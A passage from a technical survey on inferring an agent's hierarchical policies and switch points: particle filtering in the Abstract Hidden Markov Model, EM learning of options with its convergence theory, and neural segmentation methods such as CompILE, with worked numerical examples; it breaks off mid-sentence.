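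Updating the chain also takes little computation, because a termination at level ℓₜ changes only the lower part of the stack, and terminations high up are rare. If every policy stops one time in ten when the rule allows it to, the level-3 policy of a taller stack stops once in a thousand steps. Bui and colleagues assume that the probability of termination falls exponentially with the level in this way, which keeps the average computation per update constant regardless of the stack's height.

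### When boundaries reveal the switches

In the building, every room policy ends when the agent leaves the room, and every wing policy ends when it leaves the wing. An observer who sees the agent's true position at every step therefore knows when each policy at each level ends, and can use the chain to compute exact beliefs without sampling.

Boundaries also make every termination at level 1 or 2 a switch, because the policies of one room don't apply in the next and the agent can't re-select the policy that has just ended. The observer therefore knows when the agent switched and has to infer only which policy it switched to.

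As a result, the model can't represent a change of mind in the middle of a room. If a person walks halfway to one door, turns round and leaves by another, the observer has to explain the whole path as one policy with some odd moves. Noisy positions also make the timing of switches uncertain again, because an observer who isn't sure which side of a door the agent is on isn't sure whether the room policy has ended.

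### Sampling the states and terminations

In general, the observer knows neither the true states nor the stopping times, so the levels depend on one another and the chain structure no longer holds. A common remedy is a particle filter, which replaces the full belief with many weighted guesses, called particles. In a plain particle filter, each particle assigns a value to every hidden variable, including the policy at every level, and the guesses become less reliable as the number of levels grows.

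Bui and colleagues used a Rao-Blackwellised particle filter, which samples only some of the hidden variables and calculates the rest exactly. Each particle is a guess at the history of states and of highest levels of termination. Given that guess, the conditions for the chain hold, so each particle carries its own exact chain of policy beliefs. The observer's estimate is the weighted average over particles:

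Pr(oᵏ | observations) ≈ Σᵢ wᵢ × Pr(oᵏ | states and terminations in particle i)

The name comes from the Rao–Blackwell theorem, which splits the variance of an estimate f into two parts. If r stands for the sampled variables, then

Var(f) = Var(E[f | r]) + E[Var(f | r)]

Calculating the policies exactly removes the noise that would come from sampling them. At each step, each particle contains a sample of only the state and ℓₜ, however many levels the hierarchy has. Bui and colleagues conclude that the sampling error doesn't depend on K, the number of levels.

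### One update of one particle

As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose a particle places the agent in the south wing, beside the right-hand door of a room, and only the building's east and south exits are still possible, with equal probability. An agent bound for the east exit has chosen the wing policy "go to the centre door" with probability 0.9 and "go to the south exit" with probability 0.1. These probabilities are swapped for an agent bound for the south exit. "Go to the centre door" has picked the room's right-hand door with probability 0.8 and its back door with probability 0.2, and these probabilities are swapped for "go to the south exit".

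At the next step, the policy for the right-hand door takes the agent through that door with probability 0.8. The policy for the back door takes the agent through the right-hand door by accident with probability 0.1. Otherwise the agent stays in the room. A sensor then reports a position just beyond the right-hand door. It gives this reading with probability 0.6 if the agent has gone through and 0.2 if the agent is still inside.

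1. **Predict the position.** The two room policies are equally likely, so the agent has gone through the door with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45.
2. **Weigh the reading.** Going through contributes 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27 and staying contributes 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.11. The filter multiplies the particle's weight by the total, 0.38.
3. **Sample the position.** The filter draws "through the door" with probability 0.27 / 0.38 = 0.71. Suppose that is the result.
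4. **Sample the terminations.** The agent is in a new room of the same wing, so ℓₜ = 1 and there is nothing to draw.
5. **Update the policies exactly.** Going through the door raises the probability of the right-hand-door policy from 0.5 to 0.4 / 0.45 = 0.89. Working up the chain, the probability of "go to the centre door" rises to 0.73 and that of the east exit to 0.69.
6. **Refill the stack.** The beliefs about the wing and building policies carry over. The belief about the new room policy comes from the selection rule. If "go to the centre door" picks the door ahead with probability 0.8 and "go to the south exit" picks it with probability 0.2, the new belief is 0.73 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.2 = 0.64.

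Step 4 takes more work when policies can stop anywhere. The filter then draws a room policy from the particle's belief and uses that policy's β to draw whether the policy stops. If the policy stops, the filter does the same one level up, and so on until it reaches a policy that continues. It keeps the resulting ℓₜ and discards the policies it drew.

Step 5 does not use the sensor reading, because it takes the particle's sampled position as the true one. Uncertainty about the position is represented by the differences between particles. A copy of this particle that drew "still in the room" would give the east exit a probability of 0.35. The average over many copies would be 0.71 × 0.69 + 0.29 × 0.35 = 0.59, which is also the exact answer.

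Over many steps, most particles come to represent unlikely histories and lose nearly all their weight. Bui and colleagues therefore added a resampling step, which copies high-weight particles and drops low-weight ones. They describe it as crucial for controlling the error.

### The experiments

Bui and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated agent in the eight-room building. They set the policies' probabilities by hand and added noise that could shift the reported position to any of the eight neighbouring squares. They ran their filter and a plain particle filter 50 times at each of several sample sizes and measured how much the estimated probabilities of the building exits varied between runs.

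In both filters, the variation shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of particles. The curves that Bui and colleagues fitted give a standard deviation of about 0.08 for the plain filter and 0.017 for theirs at 10,000 particles. Their filter takes about twice as long to update each particle, but it still needed only roughly an eighth of the plain filter's computing time to reach the same accuracy.

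The second test was a live surveillance system in a corridor, a computer laboratory and two offices. Six fixed cameras reported people's positions about twice a second, and the system processed these reports in real time on two one-gigahertz computers. The observer's model divided the floor into seven regions, including the areas around a printer and two servers. It had nineteen policies at the bottom level, four in the middle, and two at the top for leaving by the left or right end of the corridor. On this data the new filter was about five times as efficient as the plain one.

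The paper gives two people as examples. The first walked towards the left exit, and the probability that he would use it rose. He then went into the laboratory, and the probability hardly changed for about 250 time steps. The model had only one middle-level policy for the laboratory, so his behaviour there could give no evidence about which exit he would use. The probability of the left exit fell when he came out and turned right into an office, then approached 1 once he left the office and headed left.

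His stop at one of the servers shows that waiting can be evidence. At first, "using the server" and "passing through" were equally likely, but "using the server" became more probable the longer he stayed. The system also recognised that the second person was just walking around the laboratory.

These results support the claim about efficiency better than the claim about recognition. The variation between runs measures sampling noise, which could be very low even if the filter's model were wrong. The only evidence for recognition is the examples, with no error rate over a larger group of people. Both hierarchies had three levels, so the experiments don't test whether accuracy holds up as levels are added. The only support for that is the argument about what the filter has to sample.

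### Policies with memory

Every policy in the model chooses based only on the current state, which is awkward for errands that have an order. Suppose a laboratory user goes to a server and then to the printer. When the user is in the middle of the room, the right next step depends on whether they have already visited the server, which their position doesn't show.

For a fixed sequence of m sub-policies, Bui and colleagues suggest turning the termination indicator into a counter from 1 to m + 1. The counter records how far along the sequence the agent is, and its last value means that the sequence has finished. In principle one could also add the progress of every policy to the state, but the number of states would then grow exponentially with the number of levels.

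A later extension of the model gives each policy an internal memory whose next value depends on its current value but not on earlier ones. The extended model can represent a wider range of plans than the original, and a Rao-Blackwellised particle filter still works for it.

### Teams

Saria and Mahadevan (2004), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition in Multiagent Systems*, extend the model to agents that work together. The team shares joint policies, such as "complete a pass" in football, above a certain level of the hierarchy, while below it each agent has its own stack of policies, which it follows independently. Saria and Mahadevan compare two rules for when the team makes a new joint choice.

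Under the "all" rule, the team chooses again only when every member has finished. A pass, for example, ends when one player has kicked the ball and the other has received it. A member who finishes early waits, so an observer who sees a player standing still can't conclude that the team has moved on.

Under the "any" rule, the first member to finish ends the task for everyone. Two players chasing a ball both stop when one of them gets it. This breaks the rule that a policy stops only after the one below it, because the other player drops its whole stack of individual policies partway through. It also helps the observer, since one player's visible success shows when the teammate switched.

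Given the states and terminations, the belief is again compact. It is a tree, with the joint policies as the trunk and one branch for each agent. Under the "all" rule, the average computation per update grows linearly with the number of agents, n. Under the "any" rule, it can grow as n log n, because a larger team is more likely to include an agent that has just finished a high-level policy. Saria and Mahadevan inferred the logarithmic factor from a plot of their formula for this computation, for up to 1,000 agents. Like Bui's, the formula assumes that terminations become exponentially rarer at higher levels.

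In their experiment, two simulated agents moved around a laboratory with two doors, and the observer had to infer whether they meant to leave together or separately. On a run of 15 steps under the "all" rule, a filter with 500 particles gave probabilities similar to those of exact inference. The probabilities were also similar on a run under the "any" rule, in which the agents went to answer a knock at the door and then a telephone rang. This shows that the approximation can work for two agents on one short run under each rule, but it doesn't test the larger teams that the complexity analysis is about.

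### Recent work

Work from 2025 and 2026 keeps parts of this approach. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), a robot that shares control with a human uses a particle filter to track the human's goal. Each particle is a guess at the current goal, the human's actions supply the evidence, and a transition model allows the goal to change. The hidden variable is a single goal, whereas Bui's observer tracks a stack of policies, each with its own stopping rule.

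*WoRD* (2026) also infers a goal from noisy positions as they arrive, but uses a diffusion model, a kind of generative neural network. The observer needs no map once its model has been trained or configured in the same environment. The method assumes a known, finite set of goals and an agent that heads for one of them throughout, so it infers the building exit the agent is heading for but not the rooms and wings on the way.

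*A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) keeps the hierarchy. It describes behaviour with hierarchical task networks, which list the ways of breaking a task into smaller ones, and calculates a probability for each goal the agent might have. The paper presents this as the first probabilistic framework of its kind based on planning. Bui and colleagues had already put probabilities on a hierarchy of plans, but they used policies that the observer knows in advance rather than planning.

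In *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025), the observer can move to get a better view, and it treats not seeing the agent as evidence. If the agent isn't where one goal would have taken it, another goal becomes more likely. In the paper's comparison, this gave better estimates than a method that ignored the missing sightings. The Abstract Hidden Markov Model could use the same evidence if "nobody seen" were a possible sensor reading, with a low probability whenever the agent is in view of a camera.

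## Learning the sub-policies and their termination rules from unlabelled behaviour

The observer can learn π, β and μ from unlabelled behaviour with expectation-maximisation (EM), which starts from a guess at these rules and alternates between two steps. The E-step uses the current rules to compute the smoothed probabilities of which sub-policy was in force at each time step and whether it terminated there. The M-step refits the rules to the record, using those probabilities as fractional counts in place of the actual counts that labels would provide. Papers on options often call this procedure the Baum-Welch algorithm, after its original form for hidden Markov models.

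### The three-term objective

Daniel, van Hoof and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Inference for Determining Options in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out EM for options. If the hidden variables were visible, the logarithm of the joint probability would be a sum, with a separate term for each stop, each choice of sub-policy and each action. The observer has only beliefs about the hidden variables, so the M-step maximises the average of that sum over those beliefs. In the form that Zhang and Paschalidis use, the objective is 1/T times the total of three sums:

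- termination: Σₜ Σₒ [ Pr(oₜ₋₁ = o, bₜ = 1 | record) × log β(sₜ, o) + Pr(oₜ₋₁ = o, bₜ = 0 | record) × log(1 − β(sₜ, o)) ]
- action: Σₜ Σₒ Pr(oₜ = o | record) × log π(aₜ | sₜ, o)
- selection: Σₜ Σₒ Pr(oₜ = o, bₜ = 1 | record) × log μ(o | sₜ)

The termination sum starts at step 2 and the others at step 1. The E-step computes the probabilities from the old rules, and the M-step holds those probabilities fixed while it adjusts the rules inside the logarithms. The environment's transition probabilities add only a constant, so they drop out again. If the three rules share no parameters, the observer can fit each one separately, and each fit is an ordinary prediction problem with weighted examples.

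Each step is a training example for sub-policy o's termination rule, since o either stopped or continued on reaching sₜ. The example's weight is the probability that o was running just before. Its target is the probability that o stopped, given that it was running, rather than a yes-or-no label. Daniel and colleagues fit the rule with logistic regression.

The observer saw which action the agent took but is uncertain whether sub-policy o was in force at that step. Fitting o's action rule therefore means weighting each action by the probability that o was in force when the agent took it.

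The selection rule applies only at steps where the agent chose a sub-policy. Each step is therefore weighted by the probability that a termination happened there, and the target is the probability that the agent chose each sub-policy, given that termination.

A round of EM never makes the record less probable under the fitted rules. Up to a constant, the M-step objective is a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the record. Giammarino and Paschalidis show that the gap is the divergence between the beliefs used for averaging and the correct beliefs under the rules being tried. The E-step closes the gap at the current rules, so any M-step that raises the bound also raises the likelihood. (Zhang and Paschalidis drop a term for a stop at the first step, which has little effect in a long record.) EM may still converge to a local maximum that is lower than the global one.

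### One round on five moves

Take the agent on a line again, with its moves right, right, left, left, left. Suppose the observer's current rules are the ones used before: each sub-policy moves in its own direction nine times in ten and stops with probability 0.1, and the agent then picks either one with equal probability. The two are equally likely to be in force at step 1, so the first chance to learn anything about stopping comes at step 2. The E-step gives these smoothed probabilities:

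| Step | Right-going was running just before | Right-going stopped here | Left-going was running just before | Left-going stopped here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.839 | 0.114 | 0.161 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 0.770 | 0.675 | 0.230 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.100 | 0.076 | 0.900 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 0.026 | 0.009 | 0.974 | 0.057 |
| Total, before rounding | 1.735 | 0.875 | 2.265 | 0.130 |

The M-step divides each sub-policy's expected number of stops by its expected number of opportunities to stop. The termination probability becomes 0.875 / 1.735 = 0.50 for the right-going sub-policy and 0.130 / 2.265 = 0.06 for the left-going one. If the observer knows that the two share a termination probability, it pools the counts and gets 1.004 / 4 = 0.25.

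The other rules change too. The chance that the right-going sub-policy moves right becomes 0.91, and the chance that the left-going one moves left becomes 0.88. The high-level policy's chance of picking "right-going" after a stop falls from 0.5 to 0.06, because nearly all the probable stops led to "left-going".

Suppose the observer refits only the shared termination rate and keeps everything else fixed. The first round of EM raises the probability of the record from 0.019 to 0.034. Further rounds raise it to 0.043, where the rate settles at about 0.54. The record has about one apparent switch in four opportunities, and half of all stops lead back to the same sub-policy, so a rate near one half fits best. If the agent's true rate were 0.1, this estimate would be wrong by a factor of five even though EM had worked correctly, because five moves are too few to estimate the rate reliably.

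### Early experiments

Daniel and colleagues tried the method on a pendulum that a motor has to swing upright. The motor is too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so it must first swing it back and forth. They wrote a noisy controller by hand, with one rule for balancing near the top and others for building up speed, and recorded five runs of up to 100 steps each. They then ran EM on these recordings with three sub-policies available, each with a linear rule for the motor's force.

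The fit used only two of the three sub-policies, one for speeding up and one for balancing. The third learned a termination rule that stops it almost immediately in nearly every state. In ten trials, the likelihood usually stopped rising after about five rounds, and the learned policy's movements closely resembled the recorded ones. One of the two working sub-policies had an asymmetrical termination rule, although the task is symmetrical. Daniel and colleagues attribute this to the small number of noisy runs. They say they expect the method to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour, but not to find the demonstrator's own sub-policies.

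A full M-step is practical for a linear rule. For a deep neural network it would mean training the network to completion in every round. Fox and colleagues replaced it with a single gradient step, in an algorithm called Discovery of Deep Options. It rests on this identity:

∇ log Pr(record) = Σ Pr(hidden sequence | record) × ∇ log Pr(record, hidden sequence)

The sum runs over all sequences of sub-policies and terminations, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the networks' parameters. The log-probability on the right splits into terms for stops, choices and actions, weighted by the same smoothed probabilities as in EM. One gradient step on the M-step objective, with freshly computed weights, is therefore an exact gradient step on the likelihood.

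Fox and colleagues also used the algorithm to build taller hierarchies from the bottom up. They fixed the high-level policy so that it chose every sub-policy equally often, learned the lowest level of sub-policies, added them to the available actions and repeated the process. Fixing the high-level policy did little harm in their grid-world tests and sometimes helped.

Their test on surgical recordings is the most relevant to the timing of switches. Eight surgeons of varying skill each performed three training exercises (needle passing, suturing and knot tying) five times with a da Vinci surgical robot. Experts had labelled the activity in every video frame, but Fox and colleagues fitted their model without those labels. They counted an inferred boundary as correct if exactly one expert boundary fell in a 300-millisecond window around it. The model's boundaries were correct 72% of the time,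 compared with 14% for random guessing.

That is good evidence that the boundaries are not arbitrary. But the score leaves out expert boundaries that the algorithm missed altogether. It also doesn't test whether the same sub-policy returns each time a surgeon repeats the same activity.

*DDCO* (Krishnan, Fox and colleagues, 2017) extended the algorithm to continuous controls, such as the speeds of a robot's joints. Each sub-policy predicts an average control, and the action term becomes a squared error, again weighted by the probability that the sub-policy was active. The high-level policy can also issue a control directly in states where no sub-policy fits.

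In their main simulation, an arm with three links pushes a box to a series of random positions without toppling it. The geometry calls for two different strokes, a forehand and a backhand. A motion planner supplied the demonstrations. A single neural network needed 60 of them to reach the maximum reward, and a hierarchy of two such networks needed 30. (The paper's abstract gives a threefold saving, but this comparison gives a twofold one.)

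Krishnan and colleagues also trained policies on 100 demonstrations of a real surgical robot picking up a needle and inserting it into artificial tissue. The hierarchy succeeded in eight attempts out of ten, a set of separate networks for the fifteen time steps in six, and a single network in three, but they note that these differences are not statistically significant. Both experiments concern learning a task from fewer examples. The planner that demonstrated the pushing had no sub-policies to recover, so its data can't be used to check whether the inferred switches were right.

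### The omission in the 2016 derivation

Zhang and Paschalidis traced the error in the earlier smoothing formula to the way Daniel and colleagues defined the two messages. Both definitions take the states as given. The backward message, for example, is the probability of the later actions given the later states and the current sub-policy. Multiplying the two messages then leaves out a factor:

Pr(sₜ₊₁, …, s_T | sₜ, aₜ, oₜ, bₜ)

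This is the probability of reaching the later states. On the line, it contains nearly all the later evidence about the current sub-policy, because each new position shows which move led to it. Once the later positions are given, every later move except the last is certain whichever sub-policy is in force, so it adds no further evidence.

The mistake may have had little practical effect. Apart from the failure term that Zhang and Paschalidis add, the recursions in the two papers have the same form, and a program that follows them computes the correct weights. The 2016 paper misstates what the backward recursion computes. Giammarino and Paschalidis repeat the old definitions in 2021, above the same recursions.

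### The convergence theorem

The main result of Zhang and Paschalidis concerns how close EM gets to the true rules, not just whether the likelihood rises. Write θ* for the true parameters of the three rules, θ₀ for the first guess and θₙ for the estimate after n rounds. The theorem gives a bound on the distance between estimate and truth that holds in every round at once, with probability at least 1 − q:

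‖θₙ − θ*‖ ≤ κⁿ × ‖θ₀ − θ*‖ + Δ / (1 − κ)

The observer can choose how small to make q and Δ, and for each choice the bound holds once the record is long enough. The first part of the bound shrinks by the factor κ in each round, while the second stays the same. With infinite data, each round would shrink the estimate's distance from the truth by at least the factor κ. With a finite record, each round also adds an error of at most Δ. Later rounds shrink the earlier errors, so the total added error can't exceed Δ(1 + κ + κ² + …) = Δ / (1 − κ). For example, suppose κ is 0.5, Δ is 0.01 and the first guess is 0.2 from the truth. After five rounds the estimate is within about 0.026 of the truth. More rounds can't bring the guarantee below 0.02, but a longer record can, because it allows a smaller Δ.

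The assumptions are as follows:

- The agent's sub-policies follow a modified options model, explained below, and the observer knows the form of the rules, including the number of sub-policies. There are finitely many states and actions.
- Every rule gives every outcome a positive probability. Any sub-policy may take any action, and may stop or continue, in any state, and the high-level policy may choose any sub-policy anywhere. These probabilities change smoothly with the parameters.
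- The record begins after the agent has settled into its long-run pattern of states and sub-policies.
- With infinite data and weights computed from the true rules, the M-step objective is strongly concave. It has a single peak over the whole range of parameters and curves downwards in every direction by at least a fixed amount.
- From any guess near the truth, the M-step has exactly one best answer, with infinite data and with the actual record.
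- The first guess lies within some distance r of the truth.
- κ is less than 1.

The number κ is the change in the objective's slope when the E-step uses slightly wrong rules, divided by the objective's curvature. It should be small when the sub-policies behave so differently that even a poor guess assigns most steps to the right one. Zhang and Paschalidis say the condition is hard to check for any practical model. They also give no formula for the required record length, because that length depends on the form of the rules.

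### Mixing, and the added failures

The objective is an average over time steps, but the law of large numbers doesn't directly show that it converges as the record grows, because each smoothed weight depends on the whole record and changes whenever the record gets longer. Zhang and Paschalidis compare each weight with the one that an endless record would give. Away from the ends of the record, the two are almost equal if the distant past and future hardly affect the belief about the present. Their proof requires the hidden variables to mix, meaning that the influence of their starting values fades over time.

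The simplest mixing condition is that every hidden value can follow every other in one step with at least some fixed probability. Ordinary options fail this condition because the hidden value is a pair, made up of the sub-policy and the termination indicator. The pair "left-going, continued" can occur only if the left-going sub-policy was already running, so an agent that is right-going now can't be in that pair one step later. In the example, it can get there in two steps with probability 0.045, by first stopping and picking "left-going" (probability 0.05) and then continuing (probability 0.9).

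In the modified model, "options with failure", an agent whose sub-policy hasn't stopped keeps it with probability 1 − ζ, and with probability ζ draws a sub-policy uniformly from the full list. With ζ = 0.1, the right-going agent reaches "left-going, continued" in a single step with probability 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5, which also happens to be 0.045. Every pair can now follow every other, so the proof holds.

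So ordinary options can mix, but not in one step. Zhang and Paschalidis prove that, without failures, the whole process settles into a unique long-run pattern if the rules give every outcome a positive probability and some action can lead from any state to any other. They suggest that a condition spanning several steps might extend the theorem to ordinary options, but do not prove this.

### A test with known sub-policies

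Zhang and Paschalidis illustrated the theorem with four states in a row and two sub-policies, one for each end. A move to the right takes the agent to a random state at or to the right of its current one, and a move to the left does the reverse. The agent picks the sub-policy for the nearer end with probability 0.6, and each sub-policy moves towards its own end with probability 0.7. A sub-policy stops with probability 0.8 when the agent reaches its end and 0.2 elsewhere. The failure probability is 0.1 and is given to the learner. EM had to learn the three remaining parameters, and it started only 0.1 away from the true value of each.

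Zhang and Paschalidis ran EM on 50 records each of 5,000, 8,000 and 10,000 steps. The average error fell exponentially at first and ended lower for longer records, as the theorem predicts. After about 300 rounds it rose slightly and then levelled off, because on some records EM had drifted to a poor solution. They suggest that stopping early could help.

Unlike in the pendulum and box-pushing tests, the data here came from an agent with real hidden sub-policies, so the test gives some evidence about whether the method can recover them. It is also a very easy case. Even so, κ couldn't be verified to be below 1, so strictly the theorem can't be applied to this example.

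### What the theorem leaves open for a trained agent

The theorem requires both stopping and continuing to be possible everywhere, which rules out many ordinary hierarchical agents. The hallway options in the four-room grid never stop inside the room and always stop outside it, and the taxi driver's "go to work" always stops at work. One could replace the zero probabilities with tiny ones, but the record of behaviour might then have to be extremely long.

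Requiring behaviour to have settled into its long-run pattern before the record starts also excludes many data sets, because a demonstration usually begins at the start of a task and ends when the task is done. Zhang and Paschalidis show that the starting point matters less over time if every state can be reached from every other in one step by some action, so an observer could discard the beginning of a long record. A taxi doesn't meet this condition because it can't cross town in one step, though its behaviour might still settle into a long-run pattern for other reasons.

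For a trained neural network, the assumption about the form of the rules is probably the hardest to meet, because the observer doesn't know how many sub-policies the network has, or whether it has any. If the observer also fits neural networks, there is no longer a single peak, since exchanging two hidden units changes the parameters but not the behaviour. Zhang and Paschalidis point out that a version with gradient steps would need the right curvature only near the true parameters. That version would be closer to Fox and colleagues' method, but networks that behave identically would still be a problem for a theorem about distances between parameters.

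If the agent is still learning, there is no fixed θ* for the estimate to converge to. Even an observer who knows the rules perfectly can't be certain when the switches happened. In the five-move example, the observer knew the rules, and the smoothed probability of a switch at step 3 was still only 0.67.

### Learning as the data arrive

The online version by Giammarino and Paschalidis omits the backward pass. It summarises the record so far in a running table of the expected frequency of each combination of old sub-policy, termination indicator, new sub-policy, state and action. This table is enough for the M-step, because all three sums in the objective depend only on these frequencies.

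The trick is to keep a separate version of the table for each sub-policy that might be in force now. In the two-direction example, one version describes the past on the assumption that the agent is now right-going, and the other on the assumption that it is now left-going. After right, right, left, the second contains a probable switch at step 3 and the first mostly a stray move. When a new state and action arrive, the algorithm does the following:

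1. It updates the filtered belief about the current sub-policy.
2. For each possible current sub-policy, it averages the old versions of the table according to which sub-policy probably came before.
3. It adds the new event, with weight 1/T for the T-th pair, and scales the old frequencies by 1 − 1/T.
4. It averages the versions according to the filtered belief, refits the rules and discards the pair.

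Two more left moves make "left-going" much more probable, so the version with the switch gets more weight. As in smoothing, later evidence changes the estimate of what happened at earlier steps, although the algorithm never returns to those steps. But it doesn't recompute the old frequencies when the rules improve, so early entries still reflect early guesses. The algorithm delays the first M-step until a minimum number of pairs has arrived, because the objective can cause numerical problems with very few pairs.

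With K sub-policies, one batch E-step takes time proportional to T × K², and one online update takes time proportional to K³ times the number of distinct state-action combinations seen. Each online update is therefore faster if the agent keeps returning to a small set of states. But the online version performs an update for every state-action pair in the data, while the batch version may need only a few dozen sweeps through it. Giammarino and Paschalidis therefore compared the two experimentally.

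The comparison used four standard tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a pendulum, landing a spacecraft and crossing a random grid world. Both versions trained the same networks, with two sub-policies, for the same time on the same hardware. The grid world was repeated 30 times and the other tasks 10 times, and each learned policy's score was its average reward over 100 episodes. The online version did better on the grid world, and the two versions did about equally well on the other three tasks, where the agent rarely sees exactly the same state twice.

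The demonstrations came from standard algorithms without sub-policies, or in one case from a hand-written rule, so only reward could be compared. The objective also includes terms that favour sub-policies used about equally often, in different states and with different actions. These terms make the sub-policies easier to tell apart, but some of the resulting structure comes from the terms rather than from the demonstrations. The paper does not prove that the online version converges.

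### Where the search starts

All these methods improve on a first guess, and the result can depend on that guess. The simplest failure occurs when two sub-policies start with identical rules and equal chances of selection. The E-step then gives them equal weights at every step, the M-step makes them identical again, and they never separate. Initializing them randomly avoids this.

The initial termination probability matters less, within limits. Daniel and colleagues varied it for an agent learning from rewards in a grid world. To incorporate the rewards, they multiplied each EM weight by a number that is larger for better actions. With eight sub-policies, results differed little for starting values around 0.5 but were worse for very low ones.

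Poor solutions seem to be more common with more flexible models. Fox and colleagues suspect this is why a fixed high-level policy sometimes worked better than a learned one. The usual remedy is to run EM from several starts and keep the result with the highest likelihood. Zhang and Paschalidis mention another remedy, starting EM from the estimate of a spectral method, which fits a hidden-variable model by matrix algebra. EM usually improves on that estimate.

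Two fits to the same demonstrations can place the switches differently. Fox and colleagues generated ten demonstrations in a two-room grid, each leading from a point in one room to a point in the other, and fitted two sub-policies to them. In one fit, the first sub-policy went from the left room to the right room and the second went back. In another, they first grouped similar states and actions into clusters and initialised each sub-policy from one cluster. One sub-policy then led out of either room to the centre, and the other led from the centre into either room. An agent that walks from left to right follows a single sub-policy all the way under the first fit but switches in the middle under the second.

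## Neural segmentation models and the number of sub-policies

The two fits to the two-room demonstrations accounted for the same moves with different switches. Neural networks make this problem worse, because a flexible enough network can reproduce a record almost perfectly from segments unrelated to how the agent chose its actions.

### Two collapsed solutions

Suppose an agent walks right along a corridor, picks up a parcel at the far end and carries it back. The state includes whether the agent is holding the parcel. The natural description has two sub-policies, fetching and returning, with a switch at the pickup. But a single sub-policy that never stops can produce the same behaviour, since it can go right without the parcel and left with it. So can three sub-policies, one for each action (right, pick up, left), that stop after every step so that the high-level policy picks the next action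 from the state. All three descriptions give every observed action a probability of 1, so we can't use likelihood to choose between them.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022) found in *Learning Options via Compression* that this happens in practice even on simple tasks. In their version of the first collapse, each whole record gets its own sub-policy.

If the state left out the parcel, the agent would move in both directions on the same squares. A single sub-policy could then give each of those moves a probability of one half at best, and so could sub-policies that stop after every step. The description with a switch at the pickup would have a higher likelihood. Likelihood therefore rules out the collapsed solutions only where the past helps to predict the next action beyond what the current state already provides.

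One remedy is to penalize every switch, which an observer's assumed termination rate already does. In the two-direction example, keeping the same sub-policy is 19 times as probable as switching, so the penalty for a switch is log 19 = 2.94 nats. But an observer who also learns the rate can lose this protection. When EM refitted the rate to the five moves and settled at 0.54, the penalty fell to 1.0 nat.

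A fixed penalty can't weaken in this way. *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) trains agents that learn options from reward, and subtracts a fixed "deliberation cost" whenever the agent switches to a new option. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) replaces the fixed penalty with one that the agent learns for each state and option. Both methods affect how the agent itself switches. If an observer instead adds a penalty when segmenting another agent's behaviour, the number of switches it finds depends partly on the penalty it chose.

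Another remedy is a minimum duration. Jiang and colleagues make every sub-policy run for at least three steps during training, because one-step solutions are hard to escape. *Tokens of Motion* (2026), which segments recorded movements so that humanoid robots can reuse them, skips any boundary within eight frames of the previous one. Such rules stop a model from switching at every step, but they don't stop it from using a single sub-policy for the whole sequence. If they still apply after training, the model also misses real segments shorter than the minimum.

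An information bottleneck limits how much the sequence of sub-policies can reveal about the record. Jiang and colleagues look for the segmentation with the shortest description, among those that fit the data well enough:

description length = (average number of segments per record) × (entropy of the chosen sub-policies, in bits)

Suppose each record has three errands of ten steps, each to one of eight equally likely objects. With one sub-policy per object, a record takes 3 × 3 = 9 bits. With one sub-policy per compass direction and a switch at every step, it takes 30 × 2 = 60 bits if the four directions are equally common. The penalty rules out the second description.

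The formula does not rule out a separate sub-policy for each whole record, because it measures only the length of the message, not the size of the library needed to decode it. There are 8³ = 512 possible lists of errands, and choosing one of 512 sub-policies also takes 9 bits. In practice, the limit on the number of sub-policies excludes this solution. Jiang and colleagues also cite evidence that neural networks tend towards simple solutions without an explicit penalty.

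### Scoring a segmentation

If the true switches are known, an observer can check the inferred ones against them. Suppose a record of 40 steps has true switches at steps 10, 20 and 30, and a method infers switches at steps 11, 20, 27 and 35. With a tolerance of one step, the inferred switches at 11 and 20 match the true ones at 10 and 20, but those at 27 and 35 match nothing.

- Precision, the share of inferred switches that are correct, is 2/4 = 0.50.
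- Recall, the share of true switches that the method found, is 2/3 = 0.67.
- F1, which combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is 0.57.

Each true switch should match at most one inferred switch. Otherwise, a method could infer switches at 9, 10 and 11 and get credit for all three from a single true switch.

F1 is low for both collapsed solutions. A method that reports no switches has a recall of zero. One that reports a switch at every step from 2 to 40 has perfect recall, but its precision is 3/39, so its F1 is only 0.14. Fox and colleagues' 72% for the surgical recordings is a precision, and they give no recall.

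With no tolerance, the F1 in the example falls to 0.29. *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories* (2026) accepts any boundary within four steps of the true one, which would raise the example's F1 to 0.86. Scores from papers with different tolerances are therefore not comparable.

Comparing the labels at each step tests whether the method gives a sub-policy the same label when it returns, which boundaries don't show. The label names are arbitrary, so one tries every pairing of inferred and true labels and keeps the one with the most agreement. Suppose the true sub-policies in the example are A, B, A, B, and the inferred ones are 2, 1, 2, 1, 2. Pairing 2 with A and 1 with B matches 30 of the 40 steps, or 75%, while the opposite pairing matches 25%.

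A method could also find all three switches exactly but give each of the four segments a new label. Its boundary F1 would be 1, but only two of its labels could be paired with A and B, and the best pairing would agree on 21 steps, or 53%.

### CompILE: predicting boundaries with a network

Kipf, Li and colleagues (2018), in *CompILE*, replaced the E-step of EM with a neural network that predicts where each segment ends. CompILE is a variational autoencoder, a model that compresses its input into a short code and learns to rebuild the input from it. It takes unlabelled states and actions, along with the number of segments, M. It produces the boundaries, a code for each segment and a sub-policy for each code. It works through a record as follows:

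1. A recurrent network reads the record and gives each step a probability of being the first step of the next segment.
2. The network summarises everything before that boundary as one code from a fixed list.
3. The sub-policy for that code predicts the segment's actions from its states.
4. The model masks out the segment and repeats the process on the rest, M times in all.

Gradient descent can't move a hard boundary, because shifting it by a whole step makes the score jump. CompILE therefore uses soft boundaries in training. Suppose the network assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 to the second segment starting at steps 10, 11 and 12 respectively. Step 10 then belongs to the first segment with probability 0.8, and step 11 with probability 0.2. The model weights each sub-policy's prediction error at a step by these probabilities. If the first sub-policy predicts the action at step 11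 badly and the second predicts it well, training moves the boundary earlier.

The training objective is a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the actions:

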